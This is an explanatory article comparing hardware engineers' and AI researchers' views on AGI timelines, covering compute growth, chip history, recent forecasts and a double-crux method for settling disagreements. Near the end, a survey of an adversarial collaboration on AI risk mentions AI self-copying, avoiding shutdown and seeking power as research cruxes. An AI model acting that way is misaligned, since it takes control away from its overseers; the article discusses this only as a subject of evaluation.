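# Hardware limits and AI timelines: why engineers and AI researchers disagree, and how to settle it

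## What the two sides disagree about

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Most arguments over timelines are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the work humans can do, and superhuman AI, which would outperform the best humans at nearly all kinds of mental work. Forecasts from 2026 range from "already here" to "never". Hardware is one recurring reason they differ. AI runs on physical chips that cost money and draw power, and people disagree about how soon those limits will slow progress and how much better software can achieve before then.

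In December 2025, Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, published an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He argued that computation is a physical process near its physical limits, that graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) no longer improve meaningfully, and that further gains in ability therefore cost exponentially more. He gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years". A week later, Dan Fu of Together AI replied with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to the company's summary, *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that current software leaves most of the hardware idle, with large training runs often reaching only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic speed, and that finished models do not yet reflect the newest and largest clusters.

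Both men are known for making AI run efficiently. Dettmers developed QLoRA, a method for adapting large models on modest hardware, and his software library bitsandbytes reached millions of downloads a month. In August 2024 he moved from that research to coding agents. Fu is an assistant professor at UC San Diego and vice president of kernels at Together AI (kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip). According to AI Engineer's *Dan Fu*, a speaker biography, he also co-created FlashAttention, which sped up the standard model design by reorganising how GPUs access memory. That work may explain some of his optimism. Together AI (2026), writing about its own staff, reports that in 2022 GPU experts thought there was little left to gain in the operation that FlashAttention then sped up.

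Both sides agree that AI is useful. Dettmers builds coding agents himself, and the notes to PodRocket's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a podcast on which the two men appeared together, list another of his essays, *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*. But he denies that useful systems will keep improving until they can do everything people do, including physical work.

### How chips turn into ability

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to turn an input such as a passage of text into a prediction of what comes next. In training, software feeds the model text, compares its prediction with the actual next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Almost all of the work is multiplication and addition, which engineers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.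 A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token.

In an invented example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at the 20% utilisation that Fu complains of, would need about 950 years. Ten thousand such chips would need five weeks. Doubling the utilisation would halve that time without new hardware.

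Running a finished model (inference) takes far less arithmetic per token than training, but its speed is also limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its arithmetic units. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. In StationLM's interview transcript *Reiner Pope*, Pope, who heads a chip start-up, describes this reading time as a lower bound on a model's response time. If the invented model above takes up 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 5 terabytes a second, each pass takes at least a fiftieth of a second, so one user gets at most 50 tokens a second however fast the arithmetic is. Splitting the model over several chips raises the limit but adds traffic between them. Operators serve many users in one batch, so that each reading of the parameters helps produce tokens for all of them. Because of this limit,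 a chip's advertised FLOP per second can be misleading, and memory bandwidth features heavily in engineers' objections.

Training with more compute generally produces a better model. Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, that relate a model's performance to its training compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes these laws as highly predictive over a limited range but notes cases where simple versions break down. Extra compute also helps after training, since an operator can let a model reason for longer or run more copies of it. Dettmers accepts all this and writes that he believes in scaling laws, but he objects to the resources the next step requires.

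### Counting effective compute

Better algorithms can stand in for more chips. If a new training method reaches the same test score with a third of the arithmetic, a laboratory's existing chips do the work that three times as many did before. Effective compute combines the two: it is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. Its growth has three factors:

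**growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × algorithmic progress**

Price-performance here means computing speed per dollar of hardware, and algorithmic progress means the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Utilisation, Fu's subject, is not a separate factor. It fits best under price-performance, because a chip that is idle less of the time does more useful computing for the same money.

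Genewein and colleagues put a rate on each factor:

- Spending on AI hardware has grown roughly 2.5 times a year over the last decade.
- Compute per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year, a trend they trace back six decades.
- Algorithmic efficiency has improved about 3 times a year. The longest record comes from image recognition, where researchers tracked how much compute it takes to match AlexNet, a landmark system of 2012. Work on language models found similar rates over a shorter period, and a 2025 estimate across many benchmarks came out at about 6 times a year.

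The product is 2.5 × 1.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. The two hardware factors give 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth they report for the largest training runs, so the figures are at least consistent. They call the total conservative but say the uncertainties in the three rates compound, so it could be much larger or smaller.

We can use the formula to estimate how much hardware limits would slow the growth of effective compute if the hardware argument is right. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase would take at these rates if one or two of the factors stopped growing. The DeepMind researchers think an increase of that size is possible by the end of the decade if nothing major gets in the way.

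| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, price-performance and algorithms | 11.25× | 2.9 |
| Spending and algorithms | 7.5× | 3.4 |
| Price-performance and algorithms | 4.5× | 4.6 |
| Spending and price-performance | 3.75× | 5.2 |
| Algorithms alone | 3× | 6.3 |
| Price-performance alone | 1.5× | 17 |

Price-performance is the smallest contributor. If chips stopped getting better value tomorrow and nothing else changed, the thousandfold gain would arrive about seven months later. Spending growth matters more, but it most obviously cannot continue, because ten more years at 2.5 times a year would multiply today's outlay by about 9,500. The hardware case is therefore stronger when it rests on limits to money, factories and power than on limits to chip design. But even if spending and price-performance both stayed flat, algorithmic progress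 at the historical rate would deliver the same gain in a little over six years. To defend a timeline of decades, a sceptic also has to argue that algorithmic progress will slow down, or that a thousandfold gain isn't nearly enough. Dettmers makes the first argument, calling the transformer, the model design behind nearly all current systems, close to physically optimal.

The arithmetic treats the factors as independent, which favors the optimists. The factors probably aren't independent, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on chips. A freeze in hardware could therefore slow algorithmic progress too.

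It is also uncertain how much AI systems improve as effective compute grows. Genewein and colleagues say that exponential growth in effective compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in what the best systems can do. Dettmers holds that linear progress needs exponential resources. Tenfold growth every year is exponential, so by his rule it would produce steady improvement for as long as it lasted. His conclusion depends on the growth ending soon, which can be checked.

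### How far apart the forecasts lie

*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts, gives 2050 as the median AGI date from LEAP, an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. That date is near the long end of the current range. In this forecast, AGI means a system that beats top-decile professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

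The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, is near the other end. Its main milestone for most of 2026 was the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for that event had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the dates had again moved slightly earlier.

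A much larger shift came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is a higher bar than the automated coder. To meet it, AI researchers must be good enough that a company would prefer a staff of them with no humans to the world's best human researchers with no AI. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

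Their biggest reason was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on an internal index of test scores about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the tests are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute did not explain the speed-up, and guessed that by October 2026 AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of it.

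If that holds, it is a problem for the hardware side's argument, because progress nearly doubled in speed without a matching jump in compute growth. But the public version of the report leaves out the evidence for the compute claim, and METR calls the 80% a guess. Most of the tests in the index also have clear goals and checkable answers, and AI tends to do best on tests of that kind.

The 2027 and 2050 forecasts are about different events, so the 23 years between them don't measure how much the two sides disagree. An AI company could automate its own coding, or even its research, years before any system beats top professionals at nearly all desk work for a tolerable price, so one person could hold both forecasts without contradiction. The choice of event can change a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and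 colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour.

Some of the gap is real, though. Lifland and his co-authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The LEAP panel was forecasting a similar capability, yet the dates are still decades apart. The panel answered half a year before METR's report, so newer evidence may explain part of the difference. Sarma and colleagues also find, more generally, that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

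Other forecasts fall in between or outside that range. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he has since cut that estimate to two or three years. In September 2026, the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, declared that AGI had arrived. The Next Web (2026) points out that he offered no definition and that his company holds $99 billion in shares of its own customers. The blogger Zvi takes short timelines seriously, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to METR.

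Recent track records favour the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and company leaders overestimated it slightly. Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he isn't a neutral judge, and 18 months of results can't show whether a forecast about 2050 is right.

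Naam makes the sharpest reply in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the real research tasks AI can handle are far shorter than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap widened between June and October. He used little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's speed-up, however, comes from inside Anthropic. The strongest recent evidence for each side is therefore about different companies, and outsiders cannot yet check one against the other.

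## Why many engineers expect long timelines

Hardware engineers may well expect AGI later than AI researchers do, but the evidence for this is anecdotes and the views of named individuals. The main surveys of AI timelines don't test it, because their headline results don't give separate dates for people who design chips or build data centres.

### Surveys by field and employer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In *FAQ*, a guide to the method, Katja Grace explains that her team writes to every author it can reach from six publication venues. These are all AI conferences or journals, so the team invites chip designers only if they also publish AI research. Grace mentions comparing the answers of industry and academic respondents on the risk of human extinction, but not on timelines.

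The latest survey round came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the analysis covers 1,580 researchers who answered in December 2024. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The survey team thinks staff at leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at the six venues. If such staff expect AGI sooner than other researchers, the average for the whole field is earlier than 2042.

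*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports one clear difference by background in the 2023 round. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than everyone else. The wording of the question mattered even more. Respondents who named the year in which the chance of human-level AI would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave the chance for a set of fixed years implied 34 years. A separate poll of engineers could therefore differ from these results by well over a decade just because it asked the question differently.

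The expert panel behind the 2050 forecast is broader, with 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). But 2050 is the median for the whole panel, so it doesn't show whether the engineers tend to expect later dates than the other members.

Where people work seems to affect what they expect from AI. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then. Anthropic did this research on its own employees and compared them with the general public, so engineers elsewhere could fall between the two groups or outside them.

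One survey result is evidence against the idea that AI researchers overlook hardware. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that only half as much of each of five inputs had been available over the previous decade, and to estimate how much progress the field would have lost. Respondents estimated that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it the least. The answers varied widely, though, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

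The remaining evidence comes from individuals. One forum author chatted with a few GPU researchers at NeurIPS, the large AI conference, who thought computing power would peak and make AGI nearly impossible. The author disagreed with them about AGI but took their warning about GPUs seriously. Those researchers and Dettmers fit the stereotype of engineers who expect long timelines. Fu does not, although he works as close to the hardware as Dettmers does. Neither does Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about how close brains and chips are to the physical limits of efficiency and expects AGI soon.

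In this section, "many engineers" refers to some prominent engineers who expect long timelines. Nobody knows what share of the profession agrees with them.

### Trends that ended

People who have designed chips since the 1990s have watched several dependable trends stop. The most important was Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors could run faster without making the chip hotter. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

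**power = capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency**

where capacitance measures how much charge each switch has to move. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old size. Capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7, and the clock can run about 1.43 times as fast. Power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about 0.49. The area per transistor has fallen to 0.49 as well, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. For decades, each generation gave designers twice as many transistors and a faster clock at no cost in heat.

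In the mid-2000s, voltage stopped falling as transistors shrank, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink fits twice as many transistors into each square millimetre but leaves the power per transistor about the same, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. To limit the heat, designers stopped raising clock speeds. A 2023 article on hardware and AI progress in the magazine Asterisk dates the flattening of clock speeds to 2004.

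The cost per transistor then stopped falling, in 2011 according to Asterisk, even though manufacturers have kept fitting more transistors onto each chip. Gordon Moore's original observation was about the number of transistors per chip that gives the lowest cost per transistor. Engineers can therefore disagree about whether Moore's law is dead, depending on whether they judge it by cost or by transistor count alone.

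These events are central to the case for caution made by John Hennessy, a computer architect and former president of Stanford. In a January 2026 talk, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (Hennessy, 2026), he recalled that the chip industry used to work from a widely accepted plan, the international semiconductor roadmap. It lasted 25 years and ended about a decade ago because it was, in his words, "too hard!"

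After ordinary processors (CPUs) stopped getting much faster, designers turned to chips built for one kind of work, such as Google's TPU for AI. Hennessy's figures on chip area help to explain why this worked so well. In one general-purpose Intel processor, 30% of a core's area goes to control, the circuitry that determines which operation comes next, and 21% goes to computing. In the second-generation TPU, 2% goes to control and 39% to computing. Designers can't repeat that reduction, because control now takes up so little of the chip. Hennessy says the first decade of specialised chips is nearly over and that the easy gains are "largely harvested".

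Dettmers sees the same pattern beyond chips. In physics, he says, individuals could once make real progress, but experiments now cost billions and mostly rule theories out. In his view, people in a mature field can only refine old ideas, and each refinement can only be slightly better than the original. The worry is reasonable, but physics is a single example, and AI doesn't yet look like it. If algorithms are still improving as fast as the DeepMind researchers estimate, AI hasn't reached that stage.

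The history of chips also provides a counterargument, because nearly all the growth in AI computing came after clock speeds stalled in 2004 and the cost of a transistor stalled in 2011. Engineers found other ways to increase computing power. Someone who correctly predicted the end of Dennard scaling, and concluded that progress in computing was nearly over, would have been badly wrong about AI.

### Delays, faults and prototypes

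Engineers are also cautious because large systems take years to build. Getting ten times more computing by next year would require somebody to buy land, connect power and install the machines in that time. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Microsoft bought the land in mid-2023, announced the project in 2024 and was due to complete it in 2026. Lockwood, who used to help design training clusters at Microsoft, argues that researchers found other ways to improve models during construction. Long lead times can therefore both delay the hardware and commit money to a plan that may be out of date when the building opens.

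Reliability is also harder to achieve than it looks from outside the field. Suppose an AI chip fails once in five years on average. A cluster of 100,000 of these chips would have a failure about every 26 minutes. To get only one failure a day, each chip would have to last about 274 years on average. Operators cope by saving the training run's progress and restarting after a failure, but Lockwood describes how hard this gets when every part is new. Rare faults that no test had revealed appear once training begins at scale, with error messages nobody has seen before, and specialists have to watch the run day and night.

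The same arithmetic makes engineers wary of impressive demonstrations by AI agents. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Cutting its error rate tenfold raises that to 90%. A second tenfold cut, which may be much harder to achieve, adds only nine points. Agents that notice and fix their own mistakes avoid part of this problem, so how long it holds agents back depends on how good they become at checking their work.

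Chip engineers also know that a working prototype can be far from a product. Asterisk describes a team at Tsinghua University that claimed to have made a transistor only 0.34 nanometres long, using graphene and another exotic material. At the time, the most advanced commercial chips were from the "3 nanometre" generation. But a chip needs billions of working transistors, made at a price customers will pay, and not every material suits mass production. An engineer who has seen such results fail to become products will ask how much an AI demonstration costs and how often it fails.

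Some of this caution may come from knowing one's own field well. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to name an occupation that would probably be among the last machines could take over, the most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics. People know the difficult parts of their own work but tend to see only the results of other people's. If this explains the pattern, engineers will be too pessimistic about hardware and AI researchers too pessimistic about automating research. Alternatively, both groups may know where the real difficulties are.

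### Hennessy's cautious case for a near date

Hennessy accepts most of the engineers' premises. He says that demand for AI computing is growing about twice as fast as GPUs improve, and that "simply scaling existing models is unlikely to achieve AGI." He wants new algorithms, models, chip architectures and better manufacturing technology, all designed together. Yet his estimate for AGI, which he treats as broad reasoning at the level of a human expert, is "5-10 years?"

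That means 2031 to 2036, earlier than the 2042 estimate in the latest AI Impacts survey or the expert panel's 2050. The definitions differ, and his question mark suggests that his estimate is tentative. Still, one of the most distinguished living hardware engineers has a shorter timeline than the typical AI researcher in those surveys, which is some evidence against the idea that knowing about chips leads to long timelines.

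Hennessy and Dettmers disagree about whether large improvements remain to be found. Dettmers expects little from a redesign because he considers the transformer nearly optimal already. Hennessy asks whether there is a better model of general intelligence than today's neural networks, which he calls a crude imitation of neurons. He also says that to learn chess, a top human player may need around 10,000 games spread over years, while a computer plays millions in hours or days. That gap suggests that much better learning methods are possible, though we can't tell from it how to find them or whether they would work well on silicon chips.

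Part of his caution is already out of date. He gave AI an F for scoring below 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult problems, but newer models have since scored higher.

His combination of views is not unusual. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey by the news site Cybernews of 103 authors of AI papers. About 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, but 66% said that it already exists or will arrive within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% hold both views, so many of them presumably think the breakthrough is close or has already happened. Only four people (3.9%) shared Dettmers's view that AGI is impossible. The sample is small, and this survey has no separate figure for engineers either.

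### What AI researchers have watched

AI researchers have had close to the opposite experience. Dettmers himself credits AlexNet's success in 2012 to an early program that spread a neural network's arithmetic over several GPUs. Over the next decade, the same general approach kept working as researchers used more chips and data. GPT-2, from 2019, tended to lapse into repetition after about a paragraph, according to Asterisk. Four years later, GPT-4 could handle programming problems and the bar exam. People who had expected language to need much cleverer methods learned how far a simple one could go.

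They have also seen AI pass limits that looked firm. In 2023, an Asterisk article considered a scenario in which memory bandwidth, which had grown far more slowly than arithmetic speed, became the limiting factor. Training compute could then grow at most threefold by 2030, and GPT-5 would arrive in 2040. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in August 2025. The name is weak evidence, but compute for the largest training runs is growing about fourfold a year, a rate that would reach the threefold limit in under ten months. The article presented this scenario as one of several and listed ways around the problem, including faster stacked memory and Fu's FlashAttention.

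One episode supports both sides. By Lockwood's account, OpenAI and Microsoft built an enormous supercomputer to train a successor to GPT-4. The resulting model came out in February 2025, cost 15 times as much per token as OpenAI's mainstream model, and was withdrawn within months. By the time it came out, OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Lockwood infers from public clues that OpenAI trained this model on a smaller, older machine. An engineer can take the episode as evidence that scaling stopped being worthwhile, while an AI researcher can answer that the field was already making progress by another route when scaling stalled.

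Experience like this has made forecasts earlier. The AI Impacts forecast for when machines will beat humans at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest. Todd predicted in March 2025 that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: larger training runs, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), longer reasoning, and better software around the models. So far they have, and abilities have improved faster than he expected. Daily use probably also makes people's forecasts earlier. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of Anthropic staff say AI cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work.

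AI progress could still hit a limit. Chip designers also had a long run of success, until the mid-2000s. Engineers and AI researchers are both extrapolating from their own experience, and we can't tell from either history which kind of trend today's AI is following.

### Where a belief comes from

Besides his arguments about chips, Dettmers says that belief in imminent AGI comes from an "echo chamber", chiefly in the San Francisco Bay Area, where people repeat the same ideas without criticism. The description has some merit. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also calls the people who worry most about extreme risks from AI a small world, whose premises others hotly contest.

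But people in an echo chamber can be right. If a hundred of them repeat one argument, we should count it once, and we still have to judge whether it is any good. Dettmers's charge doesn't help us do that. It also fits Todd's results badly, because the worst underestimates came from superforecasters and the general public, who are mostly outside this circle.

Dismissing engineers as outsiders who don't understand machine learning doesn't answer their claims about memory or electricity, even when the description is accurate, and it is false of Dettmers and Fu. A power engineer who has never trained a model may still know how long a grid connection takes. If the estimate is wrong, someone can show that with data on grid connections.

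A person's background matters more when outsiders can't check the evidence. METR's report on Anthropic is the main current example. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic said it cut material from the public version because the data was proprietary and could help competitors. A sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. For now, readers have to decide how far to trust the few people who saw the data, and they can reasonably consider that METR depends on Anthropic for its access.

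## Agreeing on the question and on how to discuss it

Before looking up data on chips, two people should check that they disagree about the same thing. Someone who says hardware is an obstacle to AGI may mean that it makes AGI impossible, that it delays AGI, or that it limits how far AI can go beyond human ability. A person can hold one of these views without the others, and evidence for one may be useless for another.

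### Impossible, delayed or limited

To show that hardware makes AGI impossible, a sceptic has to establish that the least computing AGI could run on is more than anyone could ever build and power. A slowdown in GPU progress isn't enough, because it shows how fast chips are improving, not where they will stop. Human brains manage general intelligence on a modest supply of energy, so it is physically possible, and the sceptic's claim has to be about chips in particular.

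A claim about delay depends on how much more effective compute AGI needs and how fast the supply is growing. Suppose AGI needs a million times what the best systems use today. At the 11.25-fold yearly growth worked out earlier, that would take a little under six years. If spending and algorithms stood still and only price-performance kept growing, at 1.5 times a year, it would take 34 years. If AGI needs only a thousand times more, it would take 17 years even at the slower rate. A delay of several decades therefore requires both a large gap and slow growth, so an engineer who has shown only that chips are improving slowly still needs to show that the gap is large.

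Someone who thinks hardware limits how far AI can surpass people could still expect AGI next year. The relevant evidence is about how much ability each further increase in compute adds after AI reaches human level, and what it costs to run that AI faster or in more copies. The forum author who talked to GPU researchers at NeurIPS leaned towards this view, and thought the researchers' warning might mean that AI on conventional chips can't match or beat the brain on every measure at once.

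Dettmers asserts all three. He says "never" and expects one or two more years of scaling. He also calls superintelligence a fantasy, arguing that his rule about exponential resources would apply to a self-improving system too. He expects such a system to fill gaps in AI's abilities without extending the frontier. His evidence supports delay or a limit much better than it supports "never".

Part of his case for "never" is about robots rather than chips. He counts physical work in AGI, and he expects robots to have little impact because physical-world data cost too much to collect and most of the jobs that factories haven't yet automated aren't worth automating. Someone could accept everything he says about GPUs and reject this, or the other way round.

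He also draws an analogy with biology. He argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman has to feed two brains and her gut could not supply enough energy if human brains were any larger. He thinks digital computation is close to the same kind of limit. But the limit he describes comes from digestion, and we can't infer from it how close data centres are to their own energy limits.

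Dettmers points out that small companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai have reached frontier performance without many resources, and says they might build the best model if they innovate beyond scale. He means this as a warning to large laboratories that their data centres could lose value. If he is right, though, AI ability depends less on hardware than his argument for impossibility requires.

Hennessy claims only a mild delay. His slides show the time between chip generations getting longer, but his guess is still five to ten years.

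Fu denies that hardware is about to stop progress. According to Together AI, he acknowledges real constraints and argues that today's systems are far from their theoretical limits. However, in the title of his essay he claims only that AGI *can* happen, not when. A laboratory that raised its utilisation from 20% to 100% would get five times as much computing from its chips, but it could do that only once. Even if all of Fu's numbers are right, AGI could still be decades away.

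### What counts as AGI

Dettmers complains that when people in the Bay Area say AGI is a few years off, their definition leaves out physical tasks and ignores the resources needed. His own definition includes both. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel counts only non-physical work but requires AI to do it at the level of top professionals. The AI Futures Project's automated coder has to replace only software engineers.

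*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025 by two groups with opposed views, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Two of the signatories, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, add that whether a system is AGI depends on both the system and its environment. They don't think a laboratory can reach AGI just by scaling up a model, because the system would have to learn from use in the real world, and that takes time.

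Even the difference between "most" and "all" can move a date by decades. Take two people who agree on every fact. Both believe that in 2026 AI can do half of the tasks people are paid for, and that the share it can't do will halve every four years. (The numbers are invented.) The time until only a share *s* is left is 4 × log₂(0.5 ÷ *s*) years, which gives these dates:

| Meaning of "AGI" | Tasks AI can do | Year |
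|---|---|---|
| Half of human work | 50% | 2026 |
| Nearly all, read loosely | 90% | 2035 |
| Nearly all, read strictly | 99% | 2049 |
| All but one task in a thousand | 99.9% | 2062 |
| All human work | 100% | never |

If one of them has the 90% standard in mind and the other 99.9%, their dates are 27 years apart. Someone who requires every task can truthfully answer "never", because the remaining share keeps halving without reaching zero. They could argue at length about memory bandwidth while agreeing on all the facts.

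They can avoid this by first writing down the event they are forecasting. The description should say which tasks count, whether those include physical ones, and whether AI has to match an average worker or the best one, and at what cost. It should also say whether a laboratory demonstration is enough or businesses have to be using the AI. Each person then gives a probability for each of several years. It also helps to forecast more than one event. If their dates are similar for an automated coder but very different for a robot that can do care work, they disagree mostly about robots and don't need to argue about data centres.

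But a shared definition doesn't guarantee agreement. Two people who debated timelines on a podcast in June 2023 both defined AGI as a system that can do most or all of the economically and politically useful tasks a human can. One thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2029, while the other didn't reach 50% until 2068. A year later they still hadn't resolved their disagreement.

### Looking for a double crux

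When people do disagree about the same event, they can look for a crux, a factual question whose answer would change a person's conclusion. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, popularised a method called double crux, in which two people look for a question that is a crux for both of them. It goes roughly like this:

1. Both people state the disputed claim in words they accept and say how likely they think it is.
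2. Each writes down, separately, what would change their own mind. (Most people start by listing what ought to change the other person's.)
3. They compare lists and look for a question on which they expect different answers and which matters to both.
4. They test it. Each imagines having lost on that question and says honestly how far their forecast would move. If it wouldn't move, the question isn't a crux.
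5. If the question is still too vague to check, they repeat the process on it until they reach something they can look up or measure.

Suppose Ruth designs chips and Karim trains language models. Ruth gives AGI by 2040 a 16% chance, and Karim gives it 64%. Ruth says that GPUs have stopped improving. Karim asks whether she would change her mind if next year's GPU had twice the advertised speed for the same price. She says no, because advertised speed doesn't account for memory bandwidth, so Karim doesn't need to look up advertised speeds. She says she would change her mind if the cost of a real training job fell.

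Ruth then asks whether Karim's forecast would drop if that cost stopped falling. At first he says it wouldn't, because better algorithms would make up the difference. She asks how his team finds better algorithms. Karim thinks about how many experiments they run and how many chips those experiments use, and admits his forecast would drop a lot.

They settle on a question: between 2026 and 2030, will the cost of one fixed training job, with the algorithm unchanged, fall at least threefold? At the historical 1.5 times a year it would fall about fivefold, so the threshold leaves room for some slowdown. Each of them then fills in a column:

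| | Ruth | Karim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the cost falls threefold | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of AGI by 2040 if it does | 40% | 70% |
| Chance of AGI by 2040 if it doesn't | 10% | 40% |
| Overall chance of AGI by 2040 | 16% | 64% |

The bottom row follows from the others. Ruth's is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%, and if her original forecast had been different, she would have had to revise at least one of her numbers. The two are now 48 points apart. When they learn the answer in 2030, they will be 30 points apart either way (40% against 70%, or 10% against 40%), so chips account for 18 points of their disagreement. The other 30 must come from something else, perhaps how much computing they think AGI needs, and they should look for another crux there.

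### What structured attempts have achieved

Real disagreements about AI have not produced cruxes nearly as good as Ruth and Karim's. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts in the field to work out together why they disagreed about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

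The two groups' views hardly moved. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't credit their changes to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why their views moved so little.

The organisers asked for cruxes that would mostly be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for a typical pair. In the invented example, the question about chips closes 38%. The worried group would learn most from questions about progress in alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend), and the sceptics from questions about the development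 of lethal technologies or AI visibly seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many of the usual measures of AI ability were weak cruxes.

This study was about catastrophe rather than timelines or hardware, and the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so a typical engineer and AI researcher may find it easier to agree. Both groups put the chance of AI surpassing human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 at about 90%, so even the committed sceptics mostly weren't defending "never". The groups disagreed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with medians of 2045 and 2450.

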